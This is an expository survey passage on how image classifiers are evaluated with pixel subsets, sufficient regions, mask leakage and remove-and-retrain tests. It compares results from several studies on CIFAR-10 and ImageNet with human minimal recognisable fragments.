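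"Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies" used backward selection to pick 5% of the pixels in every CIFAR-10 training and test image, and set the rest to the dataset mean. The search preserved confidence in the class the original network had predicted, even when that class was wrong, so that the choice of pixels wouldn't add information about the true label. The paper then trained new networks on the masked images with their true labels.

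| Network | Trained and tested on full images | Trained and tested on selected 5% | Trained and tested on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The original networks performed at chance on the random subsets, but networks trained on those subsets scored about 50%. Even 51 pixels chosen at random therefore contain a good deal of information about the class.

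Selection made less difference on ImageNet, where Carter and colleagues kept 10% of the pixels. New Inception v3 networks reached 71.4% accuracy on the selected pixels and 64.5% on random ones, compared with 77.2% for the original network on full photographs. When the right class only had to be among the top five guesses, random pixels did slightly better, with 85.4% against 83.7%.

ResNet50 reached 65.7% accuracy with the selected pixels and 55.7% with random ones. Hooker and colleagues had reached 63.5% with the same architecture and a random 10% of the pixels, so differences in training may matter almost as much as the choice of pixels.

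The subsets also worked for other architectures. A DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, reached 65.7% on the pixels chosen for ResNet50, the same as new ResNet50s. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues tested every combination of the three networks:

| Network that chose the 5% | Accuracy of new ResNet20 | Accuracy of new ResNet18 | Accuracy of new VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
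| ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

They conclude that the subsets are not specific to one model and contain valid signals that any of these architectures can use. The new networks could learn to classify the subsets because they had trained on thousands from the same source. The existing networks in the earlier transfer test had no such training, and they classified only 26% to 29% of another network's subsets correctly.

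Accuracy in the table depends almost entirely on which network chose the pixels rather than which was trained on them. ResNet20 scores 92.5% when trained on full images, but 94.9% when it sees only the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 chose. Removing 95% of an image cannot add information about what the image shows, so the most likely explanation is that ResNet18's choice of pixels encodes the prediction it had already made from the whole image.

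In an extreme case, a program could keep a single pixel whose position encodes ResNet18's answer. A new network could learn this code and match ResNet18's accuracy from 0.1% of the image, whatever the pixel's colour.

### How the shape of a mask can reveal the label

This is an extreme form of mask leakage, in which a retrained classifier can get information about the label from the shape or position of the kept pixels. It is the retraining counterpart of the encoding explanations described earlier. Rong and colleagues analysed mask leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), the average number of bits that knowing A reveals about B.

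Let y be the label, M the mask and x_S the masked image including its fill. The information about the label that is available to a retrained network is then

I(x_S; y) = I(y; x_S | M) + I(y; M) − I(y; M | x_S)

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The terms on the right are:

- Feature information, I(y; x_S | M), is what the masked image reveals about the label to someone who already knows the mask. This is what the test is supposed to measure.
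- Mask information, I(y; M), is what the mask reveals by itself.
- The mitigator, I(y; M | x_S), is what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the masked image. It is large when the image conceals the mask, and it then cancels the mask information.

Their example is a task with two equally common classes, in which an object is on either the left or the right of the image. A sensible explanation marks the object, and ROAR removes it. If the fill is a recognisable flat colour, the new network can detect which side is blank and classify every image correctly. The feature information is 0 bits, the mask information is 1 bit and the mitigator is 0, which leaves 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. ROAR's result would wrongly suggest that the explanation had missed the important pixels.

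If the fill blends in so well that nobody can tell where the object was, the mask information is still 1 bit, but the mitigator is also 1 bit. The two cancel, so the new network has to guess, and the explanation correctly gets a good score.

Leakage can make a bad explanation look good in tests that keep the top-ranked pixels. Rong and colleagues imagine a method that starts masking at the top of the image for one class and at the bottom for the other. A retrained network could get a perfect score from the mask's position alone, even though the method reveals nothing about which pixels matter.

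They then measured the leak in real masks by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with 1 for each marked pixel, 0 for every other pixel and no colours. With masks from one common heat-map method, its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with about 85% for a network that saw full images. A mask and its reverse contain the same information, so this result applies whether the marked pixels are removed or kept.

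This kind of leak matters only if the network can recover the mask from the masked image. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to tell original pixels from replaced ones. It made almost no errors with the mean fill, so the mitigator was close to zero.

### Remove and debias

Their remedy, remove and debias (ROAD), uses a fill that is harder to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves their equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise a replaced pixel by its exact relation to its neighbours.

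Rong and colleagues checked whether the test ranks explanation methods similarly when it removes the most important pixels first and when it removes the least important first. With the mean fill and retraining, the two rankings were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of −0.01. With the blended fill, the correlation rose to 0.61.

The blended fill also made retraining largely unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to test one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

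ROAR and ROAD are both still in use. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) evaluated a new heat-map method with ROAR on CIFAR-10 and with ROAD on ImageNet. They said they added ROAD because of mask leakage.

But making a mask less visible doesn't remove every effect of its shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90% of each picture in a collection of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 62% when they removed random scattered pixels and 5% when they removed a single random rectangle of the same area. Neither mask depended on a model, and neither could leak the label. Accuracy was higher with scattered removal because the remaining pixels were enough to reconstruct much of the picture.

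As a result, blurring a heat map tends to improve its score, because masking with the blurred map removes pixels in larger clumps. Song and colleagues found that a standard blur improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and in 78 of 81 with ROAD. Such a blur uses only the heat map and cannot add information about the model, so a better score doesn't prove that an explanation is more faithful.

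They also construct a case in which an explanation scores better if it does not depend on the model. The label is the result of the first of two coin flips. Some models rely on the first coin and some on the second, and a faithful explanation identifies the coin the model uses. Removing that coin leaves the label visible half the time. An explanation that always selects the first coin gets a perfect score, even though it does not show which coin a particular model uses.

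In Carter and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the selected pixels were clustered along the borders, whereas the random ones were spread over the whole photograph. This spread gave the random pixels an advantage unrelated to any model, which may be why they did so well. A fairer control would use random masks with the same clustering as the selected ones.

### Could mask leakage explain the 5% result?

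Nobody seems to have measured mask leakage for the subsets that Carter and colleagues used. Random subsets can't leak, because the program chooses them without looking at the image, so leakage could explain at most the gap between about 50% for random pixels and 92% to 95% for selected ones. Some or all of that gap could instead come from better pixels.

Carter and colleagues' masks could have leaked the class. They filled the removed pixels with the mean, which makes the mask easy to recover. The choice of which 51 of 1,024 pixels to keep can also carry about 288 bits, while identifying one of ten classes takes only 3.3. Rong and colleagues' result of almost 80% shows that masks on this dataset can reveal the class, but their masks came from heat maps, which may trace an object's outline and so reveal more than scattered pixels would.

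Two of Carter and colleagues' supplementary experiments provide evidence about mask leakage, though they didn't design either one to test for it. In one, they trained new networks on the selected subsets with random shifts and left-right flips. Flipping should ruin any code in which left means one class and right another, but accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points, which makes a simple left-right code unlikely. Codes that survive flipping remain possible, such as keeping pixels at the top for one class and at the bottom for another.

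In the other experiment, they tested these networks on full images. The networks trained on selected subsets with shifts and flips scored between 11% and 14%, close to chance. Networks trained the same way on random subsets scored between 21% and 37%, although full images were just as unfamiliar to them. This suggests that the networks trained on selected pixels had learned something about the selection that didn't help once all the pixels were visible. Without shifts and flips, the results were mixed, and VGG16 did better after training on selected pixels (42%) than on random ones (26%).

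An easy, direct test would be to turn each subset into a black-and-white image of its mask and train a network on those images alone. An accuracy of 10% would indicate that the mask's shape wasn't responsible for the result, while 90% would mean that the shape alone could account for nearly all of it.

Even a score of 10% wouldn't show that the selected pixels are good evidence, because the choice of pixels can also reveal the label through their colours. For example, if every image contained both red and blue pixels in random places, the program could keep the red ones for dogs and the blue ones for cats. Neither the mask alone nor the colours in the full image would distinguish dogs from cats, but a new network could classify the masked images perfectly.

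To detect this as well, a researcher could assign each image a random class, select the pixels that best support that class, and train a new network to predict the class from those pixels. Success would prove that the selection revealed the class, since a random class has no connection with the image. The experiment seems feasible because Chefer and colleagues found pixels that supported randomly chosen wrong labels in four photographs, but they did not train a network on such pixels.

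### What retraining shows about the dataset and the original network

Retraining with random masks gives good evidence about a dataset, because whatever the new network learns must come from the visible pixels. The results show that much of an image is redundant, which Hooker and colleagues attribute partly to the similarity of neighbouring pixels. A classifier that needs only a small fraction of such an image is therefore not necessarily flawed.

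Because the masks were selected, Carter and colleagues' results show only that the new networks could predict the class from the pixel subsets together with whatever the selection revealed. On CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 similar photographs, new ResNet18s reached 89.5% accuracy on selected pixels, and ordinary ones reached 88.9% on full images. But the original network had chosen these pixels too, after seeing each photograph in full, so its choice could again have revealed its answer to the new networks.

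Neither kind of mask shows what the original network used. The original CIFAR-10 networks did no better than chance on random subsets that contained enough information for 50% accuracy, so pixels can contain information that a particular network can't use. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on 5% subsets may not rely on the same features as one trained on full images, because its training data were so different.

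Suppose, as in the earlier example, that every photograph of a cow has a tag in the corner and the original classifier reads only the tag. If a researcher masks the corner of every photograph, whatever its class, and trains a new network, that network will learn to recognise cows and may be just as accurate. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the tag was unimportant to the original classifier, which had used nothing else. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem with redundant features and suggest removing more and more of the image until accuracy drops. That would show that either the cow or the tag is enough to classify the photographs, but not which one the original classifier used.

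## Region size compared across models and between correct and wrong predictions

Carter and colleagues presume that a classifier with larger sufficient regions is less prone to overinterpretation. If so, a classifier's wrong answers should tend to have smaller regions than its correct ones, and more accurate classifiers should have larger regions on average. Carter and colleagues did find smaller regions for wrong answers. But Kelly and colleagues later studied 15 models and found larger regions for wrong answers, and some of the most accurate models had the smallest regions.

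### How ReX finds a region

Kelly and colleagues used ReX, the search tool that Chockler and colleagues developed. It first ranks the pixels and then adds them in order:

1. ReX cuts the image at random into four rectangles. It runs the classifier on every combination of them, masking the rest.
2. It scores each rectangle by the smallest combination that includes it and keeps the answer. Under the rule described in *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part that is enough by itself scores 1, while five parts that are enough only together score 1/5 each.
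3. It takes the smallest combination that kept the answer and cuts its rectangles into four again. If two rectangles work only together, it leaves one intact while subdividing the other, and then swaps them.
4. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four pieces score the same.
5. It repeats all this from 20 random starting cuts and averages the scores.
6. It masks the whole image and restores pixels from the highest score down until the original class comes first again.

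This procedure assumes that the most important pixels lie inside the most important rectangles. Chockler and colleagues accept that exceptions are possible but say they have not found any in practice. The scattered dots that Carter and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 might well be exceptions. If a network can classify an image from 25 pixels spread across it, ReX will probably miss them and return a larger region.

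### Fifteen models on the same photographs

Kelly and colleagues chose three models from each of five families. Inception and ResNet are older convolutional designs, and ConvNext is a modern one. ViT is the standard vision transformer, and EVA is a version of it built to scale to more than a billion parameters. All 15 models had their final training on ImageNet. The researchers ran ReX on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and the table covers the 500 that had public labels.

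| Model | Average region | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext-V2 Huge v1 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% | 89.0% |
| EVA Giant | 5.4% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 89.4% |
| ConvNext-V2 Huge v2 | 6.5% | 6.3% | 8.2% | 89.4% |
| EVA-02 Large V1 | 6.6% | 6.4% | 8.2% | 89.0% |
| EVA-02 Large V2 | 7.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% | 89.4% |
| ConvNext-V2 Large | 8.1% | 7.5% | 12.2% | 88.0% |
| ViT Large | 9.9% | 9.8% | 11.1% | 90.0% |
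| ViT Huge V2 | 10.3% | 10.2% | 11.3% | 87.2% |
| ResNet152-D | 13.4% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 82.8% |
| ResNet152-B A1 | 14.2% | 13.7% | 16.6% | 82.8% |
| ResNet152-B A2 | 14.4% | 13.6% | 18.7% | 84.2% |
| ViT Huge V1 | 15.6% | 15.4% | 17.0% | 88.2% |
| Inception V4 | 23.0% | 22.4% | 26.1% | 84.0% |
| Inception V3 | 23.9% | 23.1% | 27.1% | 80.0% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 25.0% | 24.6% | 26.5% | 81.4% |

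Models with smaller regions were generally more accurate. The rank correlation between region size and accuracy in this table is about −0.79, where −1 means the two orders are exact opposites. Most of this correlation comes from the gap between older and newer model families. Among the nine ConvNext, EVA and ViT models, the correlation is only about −0.38, and the number of photographs they classified correctly differs by at most 14 out of 500. The most accurate model, ViT Large, needed twice as much of the image as ConvNext-V2 Huge v1.

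The families also differ in number of parameters, input size and pretraining data, so the table can't show which of these is associated with small regions. Region size also seems to vary within a family. When Chockler and colleagues ran ReX on different versions of three of these designs, a ResNet50 needed 3.3% of an ImageNet photograph on average, less than a quarter of what the larger ResNets in the table needed. A ConvNext needed 2.9% and a small ViT needed 16.9%.

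### Low overlap between models

Kelly and colleagues also compared where the regions were, using the best model from each of five families and photographs that all five had classified correctly. They measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that share no pixels. The average ranged from 0.14 between EVA Giant and Inception V4 to 0.30 between ConvNext and ViT Large.

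These scores are low partly because the regions differ in size. EVA Giant's regions cover 5.2% of the image on average, and Inception V4's cover 22.4%. Two regions of those sizes can score at most 0.38, when the smaller lies entirely inside the larger, and would score about 0.08 if both were scattered at random. The models therefore agreed more than chance would predict, though these two did so only slightly.

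In one photograph of a seashell, most of the regions clustered around the upper part of the shell, while ResNet152's region was elsewhere. This doesn't prove that ResNet152 relied on different features, because ReX reports only the highest-ranked region, and several others may also have been sufficient. The same set of regions could be sufficient for two models, with a different one ranked first for each.

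Two models can also use similar regions and predict different labels. EVA labelled one photograph "home theater", which matched the official label, and two ConvNext models labelled it "television". The regions for EVA and one of the ConvNext models were very similar in size and position, so someone who saw only the regions could not have told which model was right.

### Opposite results for correct and wrong answers

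In all 15 models, the average region was larger for wrong answers than for correct ones. Kelly and colleagues estimated the difference at 2.6% with a statistical model that accounted for differences between classifiers. This figure is in percentage points of image area, since the gaps in the table average 2.5 points. Depending on the model, the average region for wrong answers was 8% to 63% larger than the average for correct ones.

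The agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it appears, because they were all tested on the same photographs and each misclassified only 50 to 100 of them. A check on Caltech-256, another collection of object photographs, gave a difference of 3.3 points, but it used only 50 images, and the 15 models made fewer than 40 errors on them in total.

Carter and colleagues had found the opposite in each of their three CIFAR-10 networks. Regions were larger for correct predictions than for wrong ones at every confidence threshold they tried, both on ordinary test images and on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. They took this as a sign that small regions are associated with poor generalisation.

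| | Carter and colleagues | Kelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Larger regions for | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
| Main dataset | CIFAR-10, ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels | ImageNet, 1,000 classes, full-size photographs |
| Condition for sufficiency | Confidence reaches a threshold | Original class comes first, at any confidence |
| Images included | Only those whose full version reaches the threshold | All |
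| Fill value | Dataset mean | Zero, inserted after preprocessing |
| Search | Removes single pixels from the full image | Ranks blocks, then adds pixels |
| Calibration | Uncalibrated, which can affect who reaches the threshold | Has little bearing, since only the top class counts |

The fill value probably doesn't explain the conflict, because a zero inserted after preprocessing is often close to the dataset mean. Calibration is also an unlikely cause, because temperature scaling would not change the ReX regions.

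The choice of images is a more plausible explanation. Carter and colleagues compared confident correct answers with confident wrong ones, whereas Kelly and colleagues included low-confidence predictions. Suppose a model gives a photograph 0.30 for "hyena" and 0.28 for "grey fox". Masking almost any part of the image could change the answer from "hyena", and the search may have to restore a lot of the image to get it back. Wrong answers more often have such narrow leads, so the larger regions in the ImageNet study might reflect low confidence more than error.

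Low confidence can't explain the CIFAR-10 result. Even among the images above the threshold, Carter and colleagues found that confidence was lower for the wrong answers, which should have made their regions larger, but the regions were smaller. Both findings may be correct if high-confidence errors rest on unusually small regions and low-confidence errors on unusually large ones. Comparing correct and wrong answers of equal confidence in the ImageNet study would test this. Kelly and colleagues name the effect of confidence on region size as future work.

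The datasets and search methods could also affect region size. Because many of the 1,000 classes are similar, a classifier has to tell them apart as well as recognise the general kind of object. Some ImageNet labels are also disputable, so a few of the "wrong" answers may be reasonable. ReX returns a larger region whenever its ranking of the pixels is poor. If the ranking is less reliable for unusual photographs, which classifiers also tend to get wrong, wrong answers would have larger regions for a reason unrelated to the classifier's grounds.

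Kelly and colleagues suggest using region size as an additional check on individual predictions. A difference of 2.6 points between correct and wrong predictions seems too small for that. In Chockler and colleagues' ResNet50 experiment, region size had a standard deviation of 3.5 points between photographs, so the sizes for correct and wrong predictions would overlap heavily. Kelly and colleagues also say the practical implications may be limited.

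### Overfitting or tolerance of masked images

The comparison between models needs a separate explanation, because a pattern within one classifier may not hold between classifiers. Kelly and colleagues offer two explanations, overfitting and tolerance of mostly blank images.

In the table, five of the six models with the smallest regions got at least 89% of new photographs right. That is hard to reconcile with overfitting, which normally means that a model does well on its training images and worse on new ones. Carter and colleagues separate overinterpretation from overfitting for this reason. A classifier that uses a pattern found throughout a benchmark will do well on the benchmark's test images too. Such patterns could explain the small regions, but the study contains no test that would reveal them.

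Tolerance of masking fits the way ReX works, because a classifier that handles large grey areas poorly will need more of the image left unmasked, even if it relies on exactly the same features as one that handles them well. But a comparison of transformers with older convolutional networks shows that tolerance of masking in general doesn't guarantee small regions.

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, cite an earlier experiment that removed a random half of each ImageNet photograph. DeiT-S, a small transformer, kept 70% accuracy, while ResNet50 fell to 0.1%. But in their own search for sufficient regions, DeiT-S needed slightly more of the image than ResNet50. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the search used a blurred fill, which is gentler than removing patches. They suggest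 that a classifier can stay accurate when pixels are missing and still need a fairly large region before it is confident.

### Counting sufficient regions

Other researchers have counted how many regions of an image are sufficient, instead of measuring only the smallest one. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs into a grid of 49 patches. It then looked for the smallest combinations of patches that preserved at least 90% of the original confidence of VGG, an older convolutional network.

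The beam search starts with the patches that a heat map ranks highest. It adds one patch at a time to each combination, keeps the few combinations with the highest confidence, and continues until they reach the threshold. For 80% of the photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough, about a fifth of the image. Two heat-map methods, used alone to rank the patches, reached the threshold with that few patches for only about half of the photographs.

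Shitole and colleagues report about two non-overlapping regions per photograph, but their tables are inconsistent. One gives an average of 1.87. In another, 79% of photographs have one region and 15% have two, which would put the average closer to 1.2.

A structured attention graph displays the results. Each sufficient region sits at the top, and below it are the smaller combinations left after deleting one patch, each with the network's confidence. Readers can see which deletions sharply reduce the confidence and which hardly matter. In a study with 100 participants, people saw two partly hidden versions of a photograph and predicted which one the network would score higher. Those given the graph answered correctly more often than those given an ordinary heat map. The graph therefore helped people predict the network's behaviour on masked images, but this does not establish what the network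 relies on in whole images.

In *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024) asked whether the number of regions is related to accuracy. Their search divides the image into 16 groups of neighbouring, similar pixels and masks the group whose removal changes the confidence least. It then divides what remains into 16 new groups and repeats these steps until masking the next group would change the answer. After finding one region, it masks it and searches the rest of the image for another.

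In a photograph of a cat, the search found six separate regions that ResNet-101 classified as "Egyptian cat". They included an eye with part of the striped face, an ear and the stripes on the body. Kawano and colleagues then ran the search on all 50,000 validation photographs and grouped them by the number of regions:

| Separate sufficient regions | Accuracy of ResNet-101 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% |
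| 2 | 80.8% |
| 3 | 86.5% |
| 5 | 90.5% |
| 7 | 91.9% |
| 10 or more | 93.7% |

Two-thirds of the rise comes between one region and two. Dividing the images another way hardly changed the pattern, so it doesn't depend on one method of grouping pixels.

The number of regions may mostly reflect how easy a photograph is to classify. Among the images that ResNet-101 called "pizza", those with more than five regions were typical pizzas with tomato sauce, cheese and toppings. Those with only one were pizzas without sauce or toppings, or not pizzas at all. A large, typical pizza has many recognisable parts, any of which may be enough to identify it. A network that recognises pizzas for good reasons would classify such a photograph correctly more often than it would a picture of something pizza-like.

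This result also limits how large the smallest region can be. Separate regions don't overlap, so if an image has ten, the smallest can cover at most 10% of it. The photographs that ResNet-101 classified most accurately therefore all had at least one small sufficient region, and treating any region below 10% as suspect would mean flagging every one of them.

Kawano and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared networks ranging from AlexNet (2012) to modern transformers. The rank correlation between a network's average number of regions and its ImageNet accuracy was 0.93, higher than for three measures based on the network's confidence. They propose using the count to choose between models when no labels are available.

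The counts were nearly the same for training images as for new ones, whereas confidence was higher on the training images. This is convenient for choosing a model, but it also means the count isn't sensitive to whether a network has seen a photograph before.

A large number of sufficient regions doesn't show that a classifier is right for the right reasons. In a photograph with both a cow and a printed tag, the earlier classifier that answers "cow" if either is visible has two sufficient regions, while a classifier that recognises only the cow has one. Ranking classifiers by this number would therefore favour the one that learned the shortcut.

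### Combining parts or accepting any of them

Jiang and colleagues used the method of Shitole and colleagues to compare 13 networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For each network they recorded the number of sufficient regions, which could overlap, and their average size. They then deleted patches from each region one at a time and counted the smaller combinations that kept at least half of the original confidence.

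They call a network compositional if it combines many parts of the image to reach its answer, so that losing one part lowers the confidence only a little. They call it disjunctive if any of several small sets of patches is enough, and removing a patch from one of those sets lowers the confidence a lot. The table shows nine of the 13 networks.

| Network | Accuracy | Regions per photograph | Average size, out of 49 patches | Smaller combinations keeping half the confidence |
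|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 74.5% | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 (newer training) | 80.0% | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1% | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 81.2% | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| Nest-T (transformer) | 81.5% | 7.2 | 8.8 | 6,006 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 79.9% | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 81.2% | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
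| LeViT-256 (distilled transformer) | 81.6% | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

Distilled transformers, which were trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, came to resemble one. With distillation, DeiT-S became more disjunctive, its regions shrank by a quarter, and its accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points.

Region size is only weakly related to accuracy here. Nest-T and LeViT-256 are almost equally accurate, but Nest-T's regions are 60% larger. Across all 13 networks, the rank correlation between region size and accuracy is only about −0.25. The correlation between the number of regions and accuracy is about 0.56, well below the 0.93 that Kawano and colleagues found. They counted only separate regions and included much weaker networks, and a wider range of accuracies tends to produce a stronger correlation.

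Jiang and colleagues also changed individual parts of a network's design, which is more informative than comparing networks that differ in many ways. The normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal activity within a steady range, had the largest effect. In a ConvNeXt with small filters, switching from layer normalisation to batch normalisation reduced the number of smaller combinations from 3,090 to 673. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.8%, and the average region stayed at about 6.5 patches.

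With group normalisation, the average region grew to 8.0 patches and accuracy was 82.0%. The experiment gives no reason to think this version had learned to use better evidence. Batch normalisation adjusts each internal feature map separately, whereas the other two methods adjust several together. Jiang and colleagues suggest that separate adjustment lets a few very strong features dominate the answer.

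They leave open whether compositional or disjunctive networks are better. A compositional network might be harder to fool by altering one small feature, while a disjunctive one might stay confident when something blocks part of the view. The distinction also depends on the fill value, since the count for Swin-T fell from 7,268 to 1,374 with a grey fill. A compositional network could also be combining several parts of the background instead of the object.

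Jiang and colleagues tested whether networks use the same features by making a heat map with one network, then uncovering a blurred photograph for another network in the order the heat map ranked its parts. They measured the second network's confidence as the photograph was uncovered, on a scale where 0 is its average on blurred photographs and 1 is its average on full ones. Most pairs of networks scored between 0.7 and 0.9. That is far more agreement than the low overlap between ReX regions would suggest, though the score also covers stages when most of the photograph is visible.

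Pixels that mattered to VGG19 worked well for ConvNeXt-T (0.82), but those that mattered to ConvNeXt-T worked less well for VGG19 (0.65). Jiang and colleagues conclude that the older networks use a narrower set of features, most of which the newer ones also use.

### The objection to a relative threshold

Kelly and colleagues object to the requirement, used by Shitole and Jiang, that a region keep 90% of the original confidence. If a network gives its answer a confidence of only 0.2, a region needs to reach just 0.18, and the network may rank another class first for that region. They argue that such a region provides no information about the classification. They also point out that a region made of fixed patches is minimal only in terms of patches and may include unnecessary pixels.

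At the 90% threshold, the objection applies only to photographs the network is unsure about. If the original confidence is above 0.56, then 90% of it is more than 0.5, so no other class can be ahead. The objection is stronger for the counts of smaller combinations, because half of even a very high confidence can be less than the confidence in another class. A network with thousands of these combinations may therefore not give its original answer for all of them.

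ReX has the opposite problem, because it accepts any confidence as long as the original class ranks first. The washbasin region from Kelly and Chockler had a confidence of 0.04, whereas the 90% condition would have required 0.54. A study that required both the original class and most of the original confidence would avoid both problems.

### Accuracy on a dataset that contains the shortcut

All of these studies test the networks on images from the same source as the training images. Suppose a tag appears in 96% of a collection's cow photographs and in no others, in both the training and test sets. A classifier that relies on the tag might need only 5% of the image and would recognise 96% of the cows, while one that relies on the animal's appearance might need 20% and recognise 90%. The classifier that needs the smaller region would then be more accurate on this collection.

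If the tag is replaced with a green field that covers 75% of the image and is just as closely tied to cows, the classifier that relies on the field is again more accurate than the one that relies on the animal, but it now uses the larger region. The direction of the correlation between region size and accuracy therefore depends on how much of the image the shortcut covers, even though the more accurate classifier is right for the wrong reason in both collections.

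Testing on a second benchmark doesn't necessarily separate the two classifiers, because shortcuts may work there too. Kawano and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet-C, which consists of 75 sets of ImageNet photographs distorted in different ways and to different degrees. The rank correlation between the average number of regions and accuracy was 0.92. But a blurred photograph of a cow in a field still shows the field, so a classifier could still rely on it. They also repeated the comparison between many networks on CIFAR-100, but first trained the networks further on that dataset, so the networks could have learned its shortcuts. To separate the two classifiers, a test needs photographs of cows without the tag or the field, and photographs of the tag or the field without a cow.

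## How small a fragment people and patch-limited networks need

Carter and colleagues treat high confidence based on a few pixels as a warning sign because people see nothing meaningful in those pixels. But people can also recognise an object from a small piece of an image, if it is a suitable piece. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) measured how small that piece can be in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*.

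### The smallest images people recognise

Ullman and colleagues started with ten greyscale pictures, each of a different kind of object. They made five reduced versions of each picture by trimming it or lowering its resolution, and asked people to identify the object. Whenever at least half of the viewers recognised a version, they reduced it again in the same five ways and showed the results to other people. They call a version a minimal recognisable configuration if at least half of its viewers recognise it but fewer than half recognise any of its five reduced versions.

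About 14,000 people viewed 3,553 fragments online, according to the Weizmann Institute research group's page about the study, *Minimal Recognizable Configurations (MIRCs) Project*. Each person saw only one fragment of each picture, so nobody could recognise a small fragment from having seen a larger one.

*Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix, 2019) gives 10 by 10 pixels as an example size for these fragments. They have so few pixels mainly because their resolution is low. In the examples the paper reproduces, each fragment's sides are 35% to 45% as long as the picture's, so the fragment covers roughly 12% to 20% of a square picture.

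Reducing a minimal fragment slightly further often made it unrecognisable. The share of people who recognised the object fell by an average of 57 percentage points between a minimal fragment and the least recognisable of its five reduced versions. *Minimal Images Class* gives examples from Ullman in which the share fell from 93% to 3% and from 79% to 0%. Each picture contained about 17 minimal fragments, so people, like networks, can often recognise the same object from any of several small regions.

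Needing only a small part of an image therefore does not by itself show that a classifier is right for the wrong reasons. An eagle's head is good evidence of an eagle even if the rest of the bird is missing.

### The same sharp drop in neural networks

Ullman and colleagues also tested five computer vision models on the fragments, including a convolutional network. The models recognised fewer fragments than people did, and the small reductions affected them much less. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives the average drop in recognition as 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the models. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked.

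However, they had selected the fragments at the point where people's recognition collapsed. A network's recognition might collapse similarly at other fragments, so Srivastava and colleagues looked for this in VGG-16, Inception and ResNet, three networks now mostly of historical interest. They ran each network on every square crop of a given size from 500 ImageNet photographs. They checked whether shifting a crop by one pixel, or making it two pixels narrower and shorter, changed the result from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They counted a result as right if the correct class was among the five highest-scoring.

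When the crop's side was 20% of the photograph's, at least one way of shrinking the crop changed ResNet's result for almost 8% of crops. Even at 80%, this happened for almost 2%. Two rows and columns of pixels hardly ever contain the only good evidence for an object, so when a network loses the answer after pixels are removed, that doesn't prove those pixels were the reason for the answer.

These changes affected people less than the network. Srivastava and colleagues showed 40 crops and their slightly altered versions to separate groups of 20 people, and success rates differed by 14.5 percentage points on average between the two versions. The network's confidence differed by 56 points, but the researchers had chosen pairs for which the network's result changed. On six of Ullman's original pictures, people's and the networks' minimal crops overlapped by less than 6%. In a picture of an eagle,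 people's fragments centred on the head and wing, while the network's were mostly background.

Funke and colleagues then repeated Ullman's search with a network instead of people. They trimmed each picture or lowered its resolution, kept the version the network recognised best, and continued until its confidence in the right class fell below 0.5. On the same pictures, the network's confidence dropped by an average of 0.99 at the last step. They concluded that both people and networks can recognise small crops and suddenly fail when the crops shrink further, but that the crops differ between the two. The network's drop is not quite the same measure as the human one, because it tracks a single network's confidence, while the human figure is an average over many people, which would smooth out sudden failures by individuals.

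The choice of fragments still affects newer comparisons. In *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) tested over 3,000 people and a video model on crops from 36 first-person kitchen videos. People's recognition fell sharply when a crop lost a key detail, such as a hand touching an object. The model's recognition declined more gradually. It relied more on the surroundings and sometimes became more confident as the crop shrank. But the crops were again the smallest that people could recognise, so the gradual decline doesn't rule out sharp drops for the model on other crops.

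### Connected crops and scattered pixels

A greyscale fragment of 10 by 10 pixels contains 100 numbers. The 51 colour pixels that Carter and colleagues showed their volunteers contain 153 numbers, yet the volunteers identified only 19% of the images. The amount of data can't explain why people do well in one study and badly in the other.

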